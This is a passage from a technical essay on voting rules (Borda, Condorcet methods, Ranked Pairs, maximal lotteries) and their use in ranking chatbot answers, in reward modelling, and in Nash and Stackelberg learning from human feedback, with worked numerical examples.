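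This is a strong case for Borda if the ranking should reflect intensity and rankings are the only evidence of it. It is weaker for chatbot answers, because a chatbot may produce many paraphrases of one answer. Ten paraphrases ranked between x and y make the gap look large, although they provide no more evidence of its size than one would. An analyst who knows they are paraphrases has a reason to treat the alternatives differently.

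Maskin supports Borda here but Condorcet voting in his paper with Foley. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the paper with Foley is about political elections, where many people think each vote should count equally however strongly the voter feels. Maskin's theorem also covers economic policy, where the strength of preferences is often the main concern.

### Cancelling cyclic patterns

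The mathematician Donald Saari gives another argument for Borda's rule. Suppose equal numbers of people hold the rankings abc, bca and cab. Each alternative comes first, second and last equally often, so Saari regards this pattern as a tie and argues that adding or removing such a group should not change the result. Borda's result stays the same because every alternative gains or loses the same number of points, but the Condorcet winner can change.

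Condorcet's own example against Borda, with 81 voters, illustrates this.

| Ranking | Voters | Voters after cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 30 | 20 |
| BCA | 10 | 0 |
| CAB | 10 | 0 |
| BAC | 29 | 28 |
| ACB | 1 | 0 |
| CBA | 1 | 0 |

Among all 81 voters, A beats B by 41 to 40. Cancelling removes ten voters from each of the first three rankings and one from each of the last three. Among the 48 who remain, B beats A by 28 to 20. Borda's rule also ranks B above A.

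The population of three groups contains no complete set of this kind, but one can instead remove the cyclic part of its majority margins. The margins are 0.2 for a over b, 0.8 for b over c and −0.2 for c over a. Subtracting their average, about 0.27, from each removes the cyclic part and leaves −0.07, 0.53 and −0.47. Under the adjusted margins, b ranks first, a second and c third, which is the Borda ranking.

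The dispute is over whether the cancelled voters are really tied. Two thirds of these voters, who hold abc, bca or cab, prefer a to b, and someone who cares about direct votes has no reason to ignore them. Saari's argument works for people who already think that an alternative's position in the whole ranking matters more than its result in each pair.

Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) makes the related argument that pairwise majorities waste information. It adds that a rule can't distinguish rational voters from irrational ones without the full rankings. But Borda scores can be computed from the pairwise matrix alone, so Borda's rule can't distinguish them either. Beyond the direction of each majority, it uses only the majority's size.

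### Insincere answers and turnout

Foley and Maskin point out, as do Siththaranjan and colleagues, that Borda's rule gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the population of three groups, b leads a by 130 points to 120 per hundred people. If slightly more than 10 of the 60 people who hold abc pretended to prefer c to b, a would come first. In pairwise comparisons, they would only need to choose c whenever they saw it next to b.

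Under the Condorcet criterion, the 40 per cent who like *a* least cannot change the result, because *a* wins both of its comparisons whatever they do. In other populations, people can defeat a Condorcet winner by misreporting their preferences to create a cycle. Foley and Maskin argue that a well-designed rule for breaking cycles can resist this in elections. The problem matters less with paid raters, who may not care which answer wins.

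Another objection to Condorcet rules is that they can leave honest voters worse off than if they had not voted. In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that, with four or more alternatives and enough voters, this can happen under every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists and never uses chance. A group that prefers a to b can change the winner from a to b by voting.

Minimax, which elects the alternative whose worst defeat is smallest, does this in the following example. Fifteen people vote at first, and then the four in the last row join them.

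| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | adbc |
| 3 | adcb |
| 5 | dbca |
| 4 | bcad |
| 4 who join later | cabd |

Among the first fifteen voters, a wins because its worst defeat is by 3 votes, compared with 5 for d, 7 for b and 9 for c. After the other four join, b wins because its worst defeat is by 3 votes, compared with 5 for c, 7 for a and 9 for d. All four prefer a to b, so they would have gotten a better result by not voting.

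A different Condorcet rule could avoid this case, but only by penalising turnout in another. Suppose the rule elected d from the first fifteen votes, where a beats d by 5 votes and loses to b and c by 3 each. If four more people voted, ranking d first and a second, a would beat every rival by one vote and the rule would have to elect it. Their votes would have made their favourite lose. Similar arguments rule out b and c for the first fifteen votes, and everything except b for all nineteen. The rule must therefore elect a from the fifteen votes and b from the nineteen, as minimax does, or penalise turnout somewhere else.

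Borda's rule is immune to this, because anyone who prefers a to b gives a more points than b.

Moulin's theorem is a weaker objection to ranking a Condorcet winner first than it appears. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner before some people join, and all of them prefer x to y. Then x still beats y after they join, so y can't be the new Condorcet winner. Joining can therefore leave them with a winner they like less only if there is no Condorcet winner either before or after they join. Cycles are rare in elections, so this problem should be rare there too.

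### One true order and imperfect judges

Condorcet assumed that one alternative is objectively best and that voters sometimes misjudge which it is. He argued that the alternative that beats all others in majority votes is the most likely to be best. But Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of which one is best.

Which rule does better depends on how reliable the judges are. Suppose ten judges compare every pair, and their verdicts match the population of three groups. They prefer a to b by 6 to 4, a to c by 6 to 4, and b to c by 9 to 1. Suppose also that every verdict is independently correct with probability q, and that all six orders were equally plausible beforehand. An order that agrees with k of the 30 verdicts then has a likelihood of

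q^k × (1 − q)^(30 − k).

The two orders with a first, abc and acb, agree with 21 and 13 verdicts. The two with b first, bac and bca, agree with 19 and 17. If q is barely above one half, every extra agreement raises the likelihood by about the same small amount, so b is more likely to be best, with 36 agreements in total to a's 34. Once q exceeds about 53.5 per cent, a is more likely to be best, because abc has the most agreements and its likelihood grows fastest as q rises.

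The value of q seems to be much higher, since the best-fitting order agrees with 70 per cent of the verdicts. If q is 70 per cent, a is about 4.6 times as likely as b to be best. But this calculation assumes that judges are equally reliable on every pair. In the Bradley–Terry model, judges err more often on close pairs, and the model's best fit to the same verdicts puts b first.

Neither calculation helps if people disagree because they want different things. In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young uses "rationalist" for the belief that disagreement comes from misjudging true merit. In the population of three groups, the 40 per cent who prefer b to a have made no mistake, so there is no true order to recover. An estimated reliability of 70 per cent would then measure how much people agree, not how well they judge.

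Hidden context often mixes the two situations. Raters who check facts in chatbot answers may disagree because some of them are wrong, while raters who choose between a short answer and a detailed one may just have different tastes. If the data don't record the reason for a disagreement, an analyst can't use the statistical argument to decide which rule to use.

### Average utility

One can also judge a ranking by how well its first choice serves people on average. This standard can go against even a large majority. In the example of the college-admissions chatbot, 80 per cent of users would rather not read about the Pell Grant for poorer students. Suppose that showing the information costs each of them 1 unit of utility and gives each of the other 20 per cent a gain of 10. The average change is

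0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2.

Showing the information gives higher average utility, but leaving it out wins 80 per cent of comparisons. With two alternatives, the Condorcet criterion, Borda's rule and the Bradley–Terry fit all follow the majority, so all three rank the option with lower average utility first.

With three alternatives, the Condorcet winner may be the best on average even when the fit doesn't rank it first. This happens with the utilities that Siththaranjan and colleagues give for the population of three groups. The table shows these utilities beside two other sets that produce the same rankings. Each cell lists the values of a, b and c in that order.

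| Group | Siththaranjan and colleagues | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, abc | 10, 3, 2 | 10, 9, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 30%, bca | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 10, 9 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 10%, cba | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 9, 10 | 0, 1, 20 |
| Average | 6, 2.8, 2 | 6, 9.3, 3.7 | 1.2, 1.3, 2.3 |

The pairwise matrix is identical for all three sets. With the first set, a is far better than b on average, so ranking b first, as the fit does, is a serious mistake. With the second, b is best and the fit is right. With the third, c is best even though it loses to both a and b.

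Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, using two alternatives, that no method can always resolve this ambiguity from comparisons alone. They describe two populations with the same win rates, but b is better than a on average in one and worse in the other. Any method that turns comparisons into a ranking must return the same ranking for both, so it is wrong about at least one. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the proof allows an unlimited number.

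Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda's rule averages an alternative's percentile in each person's own ranking, counting a tie as half, rather than its utility to each person. With three alternatives, a first choice counts as 5/6, a second as 1/2 and a last as 1/6, however much the person cares. Borda's rule therefore gives no extra weight to the needs of poorer students in the Pell Grant case.

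Asking people to rate alternatives would avoid this in principle. If everyone reported their utilities on a common scale, fitting scores by least squares would recover the averages. But people use rating scales differently, and Maskin points out that, apart from choices involving risk, no known experiment can check how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. Ratings also make exaggeration more tempting. Even with two alternatives, someone can gain influence by overstating a preference, which isn't possible in a simple majority vote.

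Average utility is also a disputable goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness may prefer the first.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

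No rule can always find the alternative with the highest average utility from comparisons, but some rules are guaranteed not to fall too far short. Gölz and colleagues measure the shortfall with *distortion*. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility of any alternative by the average utility of the rule's choice. The distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the rule always achieves at least half of the best possible average.

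Without noise, choosing the alternative that most people prefer offers no such guarantee. Suppose 51 per cent of people value a at 0.01 and b at 0, while the others value b at 1 and a at 0. Alternative a wins, although b's average utility is 96 times as high. Shrinking 0.01 towards 0 makes this ratio arbitrarily large.

Noise helps because it gives some information about how strong people's preferences are. Gölz and colleagues assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model. Someone who values x at u(x) and y at u(y) chooses x with probability F(β × (u(x) − u(y))), where F is the logistic function and β measures how sharply choices respond to utility. This β is unrelated to the one that measured how strongly a chatbot's training follows its scores. When β is about 4.6, people choose an alternative worth 1 over an alternative worth 0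 99 per cent of the time.

The logistic curve is steepest when two alternatives are equally good. At β = 4.6, the chance of choosing x starts to rise at a rate of 1.15 per unit of utility, but over the full range from 0 to 1 it rises by only 0.49. Using these two slopes, one can bound the pooled win rate in terms of the average utilities U(x) and U(y):

p(x,y) − ½ ≤ 1.15 × U(x) − 0.49 × U(y).

If x is a Condorcet winner, the left side is positive for every rival y, including the one with the highest average utility. So U(x) must be at least 0.49/1.15, or about 43 per cent, of the best possible average. The corresponding distortion is 2.34. For any β, the limit is

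(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

Gölz and colleagues prove this bound for maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over alternatives that no other distribution beats by majority margin on average. One exists even when the majorities form a cycle, and it always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

The bound for Borda's rule is weaker because a Borda winner may lose to the alternative with the highest average utility. The proof therefore compares the two through their results against other alternatives, which applies the same factor twice. As a result, Borda's distortion is at most the square of the limit above, or about 5.5 at β = 4.6. For large β, the distortion lies between about β and a multiple of β².

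No rule can guarantee less than the limit for maximal lotteries if each person makes only one comparison and there are many alternatives. The proof uses the population in which a small minority values one alternative very highly but every win rate is one half, so a rule can only guess which alternative that is. If each person makes several comparisons, the same limit applies to any rule that chooses an alternative with probability at most 1/*m* if it loses to all *m* − 1 others.

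These results support the Condorcet criterion on grounds of average utility, at least for someone who wants protection against the worst case. They don't show that a Condorcet winner usually has a higher average utility than a Borda winner. The worst-case guarantee also depends on the noise following the assumed model, and it gets weaker as people choose more consistently.

Borda's guarantee also assumes that the two alternatives in each pair are drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that if some pairs appear more often than independent draws would produce, the distortion of the Bradley–Terry fit can be arbitrarily large for any β. They construct a chain of alternatives in which each narrowly beats the one before it but has a lower average utility.

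With three equal groups and β = 5, for example, the first alternative is worth 0.333 to everyone. The second is worth nothing to one group and 0.488 to the other two. Its average is only 0.325, but it wins 50.9 per cent of comparisons against the first. Each further step takes all the utility from the group that has most and gives the other two groups slightly less in total than it took. If almost all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the fit ranks each alternative above the one before it, so the final one comes first. A long enough chain brings that alternative's average utility arbitrarily close to zero.

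Gölz and colleagues see this as a concern for chatbot leaderboards that show new and leading chatbots more often, though reweighting the votes can counteract uneven sampling.

A similar problem can arise in chatbot training, because developers usually keep a chatbot close to its original behaviour. Suppose answer c appears in nearly all comparisons, but the original chatbot almost never gives it. Training then mainly shifts the chatbot between a and b, whose fitted scores depend on their results against c. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, most people like c best and slightly prefer a to b, while a tiny minority values only b. The minority gives b a slightly better record against c, so training favours b, although a beats b easily and has a much higher average utility. The loss can grow exponentially with β.

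The limit of about β/2 for maximal lotteries holds in both situations, as long as the data include every pair. It depends on the win rates, not on how often people compared each pair.

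## What single ranking can be given when majorities are cyclic?

When majorities form a three-way cycle, every ranking contradicts at least one of them, and voting rules differ in which one they override. The following pairwise matrix shows how much the result can depend on that choice.

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| b | 0.48 | – | 0.70 |
| c | 0.51 | 0.30 | – |

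Alternative a beats b by a majority margin of 0.04, b beats c by 0.40, and c beats a by 0.02. People who choose without noise would produce these margins if, for example, 22 per cent of them ranked the alternatives abc, 21 per cent bca, 30 per cent cab and 27 per cent bac.

### The Smith set

The *Smith set* is the smallest non-empty set of alternatives whose members all beat every alternative outside it. It is unique because, if two sets have this property, one must contain the other. If neither did, some x would belong only to the first set and some y only to the second, so x and y would have to beat each other, which is impossible.

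To find the Smith set, an analyst can start with the alternative that wins the most majority comparisons, add every alternative that some member fails to beat, and repeat until none are left to add. A Condorcet winner forms a Smith set by itself. In the matrix above, the Smith set contains all three alternatives. If a fourth alternative lost to all of them, an analyst could rank it last without resolving the cycle. The Smith set narrows down the contenders for first place but doesn't rank them.

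### Five rules on one matrix

Copeland's rule goes by the number of rivals beaten, which is one for each alternative here, so all three tie.

Minimax goes by the worst defeat, which is 0.02 for a, 0.04 for b and 0.40 for c, so the ranking is abc.

The Kemeny–Young rule scores each whole ranking by adding up, over all pairs, the rate at which the higher-ranked option beats the lower-ranked one. It then picks the ranking with the highest score. Here that is abc, which scores p(a,b) + p(a,c) + p(b,c) = 0.52 + 0.49 + 0.70 = 1.71. The next best are bca with 1.69 and bac with 1.67.

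Ranked Pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. It accepts b over c, then a over b. These two imply a over c, so it skips c's majority over a and returns abc.

Borda's rule scores b at 0.59, a at 0.505 and c at 0.405, so the ranking is b, a, c. This ranking contradicts two narrow majorities, because b's large win over c counts for more than b's small loss to a.

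In a three-way cycle, minimax, Kemeny–Young and Ranked Pairs always agree on the winner, since all three disregard the smallest majority. With more alternatives they can disagree. *p-Orderings* (Aazami and Bray, 2025) gives an election in which A beats C by 11 votes, C beats D by 9, D beats A by 7, B beats C by 5, B beats D by 3, and A beats B by 1. Ranked Pairs accepts the majorities of 11 and 9, skips the majority of 7 because it would complete a cycle, and accepts the rest. This gives ABCD, the same ranking as Kemeny–Young. But minimax puts B first, because B's only defeat is by 1 vote, while A loses to D by 7. Borda's rule also puts B first, and Copeland's ties A with B.

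Minimax can choose an alternative outside the Smith set. Suppose 49 per cent of people rank d first and 51 per cent rank it last, and Condorcet's three rankings of a, b and c are equally common in both groups. Then d loses to each of the others, but only by 51 to 49. Each of the others loses to one rival by two to one, so minimax ranks d first.

Aazami and Bray also show that Kemeny–Young and Ranked Pairs belong to one family of rules. Each rule in the family raises every majority margin that a ranking contradicts to a power p, adds up the results, and chooses the ranking with the smallest total. With p = 1, this is Kemeny–Young. If all margins are different and none is zero, a large enough p gives Ranked Pairs, because each margin then outweighs all smaller ones combined. For example, suppose one ranking contradicts margins of 10 and 2, and another contradicts margins of 8 and 5. The first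 has the smaller total with p = 1 (12 against 13), but the second does with p = 2 (89 against 104). Choosing between the two rules means deciding whether contradicting one large majority is worse than contradicting several moderate ones.

Borda's rule can also be modified so that it always ranks a Condorcet winner first. Ando, Sugimoto and Sukegawa (2026), in *Decomposition-Based Constructive Heuristics for the Linear Ordering Problem*, put alternatives with above-average Borda scores in an upper block and the rest in a lower one, then recompute the scores within each block and split again. A Condorcet winner always has an above-average score, so it stays in the top block until it is alone there. In the cyclic matrix, a and b form the upper block, and a beats b, so the result is abc. In the population of three groups (60 per cent abc, 30 per cent bca and 10 per cent cba), the procedure ranks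 the Condorcet winner a first, whereas the ordinary Borda score ranks b first.

### How small a change alters the result

The next table changes one win rate at a time by two or three percentage points.

| Rule | Original matrix | p(c,a) rises to 0.53 | p(c,a) falls to 0.49 | p(a,b) falls to 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | tie | tie | abc | bca |
| Minimax | abc | bac | abc | bac |
| Kemeny–Young | abc | bca | abc | bca |
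| Ranked Pairs | abc | bca | abc | bca |
| Borda | bac | bac | bac | bac |

If c beats a by 53 to 47 instead of 51 to 49, a's majority over b becomes the smallest in the cycle. Kemeny–Young and Ranked Pairs then rank b above a despite that majority, and a drops from first place to last. The last two columns have no cycle because a or b has become a Condorcet winner.

Borda's ranking is stable here because b has a comfortable lead. For a to overtake b, p(b,c) would have to fall from 0.70 to below 0.53. This lead also keeps b first when a becomes a Condorcet winner. When two Borda scores are close, however, a small change can reverse their order too.

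Sampling error can easily cause changes of this size. An analyst needs about 19,200 labels per pair before the margin of error is even as small as the difference between win rates of 0.52 and 0.51. With 1,000 labels per pair, c's observed win rate over a has about a one in three chance of exceeding a's observed win rate over b. If it does, all three rules that put a first in the original matrix would put b first.

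### Near-duplicates, merged datasets and computing time

Adding exact copies can change several of these results. Copeland's rule puts a first when the matrix includes one copy of b, because a then beats two rivals, but it puts b first when the matrix includes a copy of c instead. Under Kemeny–Young, two extra copies of c are enough to move a from first to last. Putting a first then contradicts three majorities of 0.02, one for each version of c, while putting b first contradicts only a's majority of 0.04 over b.

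Exact copies don't affect minimax, but paraphrases can make it fail. If three wordings of a beat one another in a cycle by two to one, each has a large defeat, so minimax ranks b first. Ranked Pairs ranks one of the three wordings first.

Ranked Pairs, however, offers this protection only for versions that everybody ranks next to each other. Suppose the original wording of c beats a by 51 to 49, and a new wording beats a by 53 to 47. Some people must then rank a between the two wordings, and adding the new one moves a from first to last.

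We would also expect an alternative that ranks first in two datasets to rank first when they are merged. Borda's rule guarantees this if both datasets compare all pairs equally often, because merging only averages the scores. A rule that treats all people equally and all alternatives equally cannot guarantee it if it also meets the Condorcet criterion.

In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, Saari's cancelling leaves 48 voters, among whom B is the Condorcet winner. The 33 cancelled voters put A, B and C in symmetrical positions, so a rule that treats alternatives alike must declare a three-way tie. Combining a win for B with a tie should give B, but A is the Condorcet winner among all 81 voters.

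Kemeny–Young is consistent in a weaker sense. If two datasets give the same full ranking, their combination also gives that ranking, because each ranking's combined total is an average of its totals in the two datasets. The 81 voters don't violate this because the two groups have no best ranking in common. BAC is best for the 48, while ABC, BCA and CAB tie for best among the 33.

The rules also differ in computing time. Borda, Copeland and minimax need only one pass through the matrix, while Ranked Pairs also sorts the majorities and checks for cycles. Kemeny–Young is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of alternatives. A standard exact method takes about n × 2ⁿ steps for n alternatives, which is about 10,000 for ten and 32 billion for thirty.

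*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) gives a fast exact method for a special case of a closely related problem, in which log-odds replace majority margins. The method works if each alternative can be drawn as an arrow on a plane so that the signed area between two arrows gives the log-odds of that pair. Sorting the arrows by angle from the right starting point in the circle then gives the best ranking. Three alternatives always fit on such a plane, but larger sets usually fit only approximately. In 3,600 sets of verdicts that language models gave on seven AI systems, the plane captured 89.2 per cent of the variation in log-odds. Where the verdicts contained a three-way cycle, the method's average shortfall from the best ranking was 44 per cent smaller than Borda's.

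| Rule | Condorcet criterion | First place always in Smith set | Resists near-duplicates | Consistent when datasets merge | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | yes | yes | no | no | fast |
| Minimax | yes | no | exact copies only | no | fast |
| Kemeny–Young | yes | yes | no | full rankings only | NP-hard |
| Ranked Pairs | yes | yes | if everyone ranks them together | no | fast |
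| Borda | no | no | no | yes | fast |

### Why no rule has every property

Condorcet's three equal groups show why ranking rules violate Arrow's independence condition, under which only the votes on a pair affect its order. Every majority in their cycle is two to one, so a rule that meets the condition and treats alternatives alike must follow all three majorities, reverse all three, or declare a three-way tie. Following or reversing them all gives a cycle instead of a ranking. If the rule declares a tie, independence forces a tie whenever people split two to one on a pair, even when there is no cycle.

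Arrow's theorem is more general, because it doesn't assume that the rule treats alternatives alike. It also applies to reward models, because a reward model's scores can serve as the kind of rule it covers, as Liu and colleagues point out.

The remaining properties also conflict, as Young and Arthur Levenglick showed in 1978. They proved that Kemeny–Young is the only rule that treats alternatives alike, gives consistent full rankings when datasets merge, and never places y directly above x if a majority prefers x to y. Kemeny–Young has the last property because swapping two neighbours in a ranking doesn't affect any other pair's order, so a ranking that orders two neighbours against the majority can be improved by swapping them.

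Any rule with these three properties must therefore share Kemeny–Young's sensitivity to copies. Ranked Pairs avoids that sensitivity, but it also treats alternatives alike and ranks neighbouring alternatives in the order the majority prefers, so it cannot be consistent when datasets merge.

### Maximal lotteries

Instead of a ranking, one can give each alternative a probability, as in a maximal lottery, which no other distribution beats on average. Let P(a), P(b) and P(c) be the probabilities for the cyclic matrix. The lottery must not lose on average to any single alternative:

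against a: 0.02 × P(c) − 0.04 × P(b) ≥ 0

against b: 0.04 × P(a) − 0.40 × P(c) ≥ 0

against c: 0.40 × P(b) − 0.02 × P(a) ≥ 0

So P(c) is at least 2P(b), P(a) is at least 10P(c), and P(a) is at most 20P(b). The first two conditions imply that P(a) is at least 20P(b), so all three must hold with equality. The probabilities of a, b and c are therefore in the ratio 20 to 1 to 2, or about 87, 4 and 9 per cent. No mixture can beat this lottery either, because a mixture's margin is an average of the margins of its parts.

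Each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Oddly, if a's win rate over b rose from 0.52 to 0.54, a's probability would fall from 87 to 80 per cent, and c's would rise from 9 to 16 per cent.

With more alternatives, a computer can find a maximal lottery quickly by linear programming. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists advantages besides the worst-case guarantee for average utility. Adding exact copies of an alternative only splits its probability among them, and a lottery that is maximal for two datasets is also maximal for their combination. The latter property doesn't contradict Young and Levenglick's theorem, which applies only to rules that return rankings.

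Maximal lotteries can change abruptly, however. If p(a,b) falls from just above to just below one half in the cyclic matrix, b becomes the Condorcet winner, and its probability jumps from about 5 per cent to 100 per cent. Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy of an alternative can affect the lottery, no matter how close it is to the original. For example, if x and y tie, adding a paraphrase of x that beats y by the smallest possible margin leaves y with zero probability.

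A small shift in the population can have the same effect. In an example adapted from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers prefer x to y, y to z and x to z, each by 60 to 40. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer z to x by 60 to 40. If 51 per cent of users speak English, the lottery always chooses x, but if 49 per cent do, it chooses x and z each about half the time.

Randomising may also be worse for everyone than choosing one alternative for certain. Suppose there are three equal groups with the rankings abdc, bcda and cadb, and everyone values their first to fourth choices at 10, 7, 6 and 0. Then a, b and c form a cycle, and each of them beats d by two to one. The maximal lottery picks a, b and c with probability 1/3 each, so its expected value to every person is (10 + 7 + 0)/3, or about 5.7. Everyone would rather have d for certain, which is worth 6 to them, although d isn't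 in the Smith set.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a chatbot towards a maximal lottery over its answers. Developers first train a preference model instead of a reward model. Given a prompt and two answers, it predicts how often people prefer one to the other, so it can represent a cycle. The chatbot then plays a game in which two players each give an answer and try to give the one that is preferred. Training aims for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, the equilibrium strategy is a maximal lottery. In practice, developers also penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour.

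Liu and colleagues prove that, without this penalty and without ties, the equilibrium consists of one answer exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. If a Condorcet winner exists, any strategy that sometimes gives another answer loses to it on average. Always giving the same answer can be an equilibrium only if no other answer beats it, which without ties means it is the Condorcet winner. If there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium contains at least three answers. With only two, one would beat the other, and a player could gain by always giving the stronger one.

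Liu and colleagues present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but the mixing depends on whether majorities are cyclic, not on whether a minority disagrees. In the population of three groups, Nash learning would always give answer a, although 40 per cent of people like it least. With only two answers, it would always give the one that a 51 per cent majority prefers.

A chatbot can also compute the equilibrium when it answers, without further training. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (*Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, 2026) draw several answers from a model, compare every pair with a preference model, and solve a linear program for the maximal lottery among them. Their faster version starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly raises the probabilities of answers that do well against one drawn at the current probabilities. These probabilities may keep cycling, so the method averages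 them over all rounds.

They prove that if the method draws enough answers, the best opponent's win rate against its result exceeds one half by at most 1.5 × ε × C, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C is one divided by the probability of the rarest possible answer. If ε is 0.05 and the rarest answer appears once in a hundred draws, the bound is 7.5, which is uninformative because the excess can never be more than 0.5. The guarantee is therefore weak for open-ended text, and they prove that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. In their experiments on three datasets, both versions of the method clearly improved on the original model, and on a summarisation task both matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model.

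Reported win rates were also higher in other experiments. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a text-summarising model trained by Nash learning won 59.8 per cent of comparisons against the same model trained with a reward model.

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested a practical variant called Direct Nash Optimization on two small language models. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares two systems' answers. After three rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o, corrected for answer length, rose from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8 to 18.4 per cent. But GPT-4o was also the judge, and during training it had supplied example answers and rated the candidate answers. Each result comes from a single run.

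This variant also departs from the idea behind Nash learning. A language model rates each answer on a numerical scale, and the chatbot learns from pairs whose ratings differ by enough. Ratings on a scale can't form a cycle, so the higher win rates are not evidence that the method handles cycles well.

### A leader and a follower

*Stackelberg learning* removes the need to randomise by having the players move in turn. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, a leader gives an answer, and a follower sees it and tries to give one that people prefer. One language model can play both roles if, as the follower, it is also told to improve the previous answer.

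In the cyclic matrix, the follower's best replies to a, b and c are c, a and b, which win 51, 52 and 70 per cent of comparisons respectively, so the leader does best with a. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the leader always chooses the alternative with the smallest worst defeat, which is the minimax rule. A weakness of this rule is that it can choose an alternative that loses to all the others.

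The follower is useful when people can ask for another answer. In Condorcet's population of three equal groups, a Nash-trained chatbot gives each answer a third of the time, so a person has a 56 per cent chance of seeing their favourite within two tries and a 70 per cent chance within three. A follower always gives the answer that beats the previous one, so it goes through all three answers in turn and raises these chances to 67 and 100 per cent.

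The paper compares the methods on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using a preference model fitted to human ratings.

| | Win rate against the original model | Against reward-model training | Against Nash training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash training | 72.1% | 60.7% | – |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |

The leader does no better than the Nash-trained model. The follower does better, but it writes a second answer after seeing a first one. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. When the Nash-trained model tried to improve its own answers, the new versions won only 49.3 per cent of comparisons with the originals, while the follower's attempts to improve on the leader's answers won about 60 per cent.

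On a larger model with 8 billion parameters, the follower's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.6 per cent and the leader's was 35.0. But the follower obeyed checkable instructions, such as a required format, 61.9 per cent of the time, and the leader 71.7 per cent. None of these experiments shows how much of the improvement comes from prompts on which people's preferences form a cycle.

### Separate rankings for each group

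If differences between groups cause the cycle, an analyst can rank the alternatives separately for each group. In the opening example, the four groups would get abc, bca, cab and bac, and nobody would have to accept a compromise. Halpern and colleagues describe how chatbot developers can sort annotators by demographics or past choices and train a reward model for each group. The chatbot can then show several answers, or choose the one that fits a user's stated preferences. Halpern and colleagues also warn that adapting to each user could reinforce existing views and narrow the information people see.

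But the analyst must know who belongs to which group, and can't learn this from the matrix. Both of these populations produce the cyclic matrix exactly.

| Ranking | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 22% | 49% |
| bca | 21% | 21% |
| cab | 30% | 3% |
| bac | 27% | – |
| cba | – | 27% |

Developers can also train a set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the pooled win rates. Models of either population would reproduce them, so a match doesn't show that the models correspond to real groups. Even with the right groups, developers still need a way to tell which one a new user belongs to.

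When the data record which group each comparison came from, a shared choice can be made safer. Khalaf and colleagues propose a *robust lottery*, which chooses among the options at random, with probabilities set to maximise the worst win rate across groups. In the example with English and Spanish speakers, always choosing x wins only 40 per cent of comparisons with z among Spanish speakers. Choosing x two thirds of the time and y one third of the time wins at least 46.7 per cent of comparisons with any alternative in either group.

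They applied this to Arena's votes, grouped by prompt language. The ordinary maximal lottery put all the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there was no cycle at the top of the pooled data. The robust lottery split the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. This raised the win rate in the worst-served language groups and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones.

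Ma and colleagues estimate a separate equilibrium for each recorded context, such as a task or a user group. Every alternative with positive probability in a context's equilibrium counts as a winner in that context. A penalty on concentrated probabilities makes each equilibrium unique and prevents small errors in the matrix from changing it abruptly.

### Tied tiers

A ranking can also leave a cycle unresolved and report its alternatives as tied. An analyst puts the Smith set in the top tier, removes it, finds the Smith set of the remaining alternatives for the next tier, and repeats until none remain. Every alternative then beats all those in lower tiers, and cycles occur only within a tier.

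Ando and colleagues cite a theorem that joining the best Kemeny–Young rankings of each tier, in tier order, gives a best Kemeny–Young ranking overall. Ranking each tier separately can also greatly reduce computing time. With three tiers of ten alternatives, the exact method takes about 31,000 steps instead of 32 billion.

However, a single narrow majority can merge all the tiers. If each of ten alternatives beats all those after it, except that the last beats the first by 51 to 49, all ten end up in one tier. An analyst can avoid this by ignoring majorities whose margin is below some threshold. In the cyclic matrix, a threshold of 0.03 removes c's majority over a and leaves the ranking abc.

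With 1,000 labels per pair, each win rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so only b's majority over c is clear. Tiers can't represent this result, because b ranks above c, but a would have to tie with both. An analyst can instead report that b beats c and leave a's position open.
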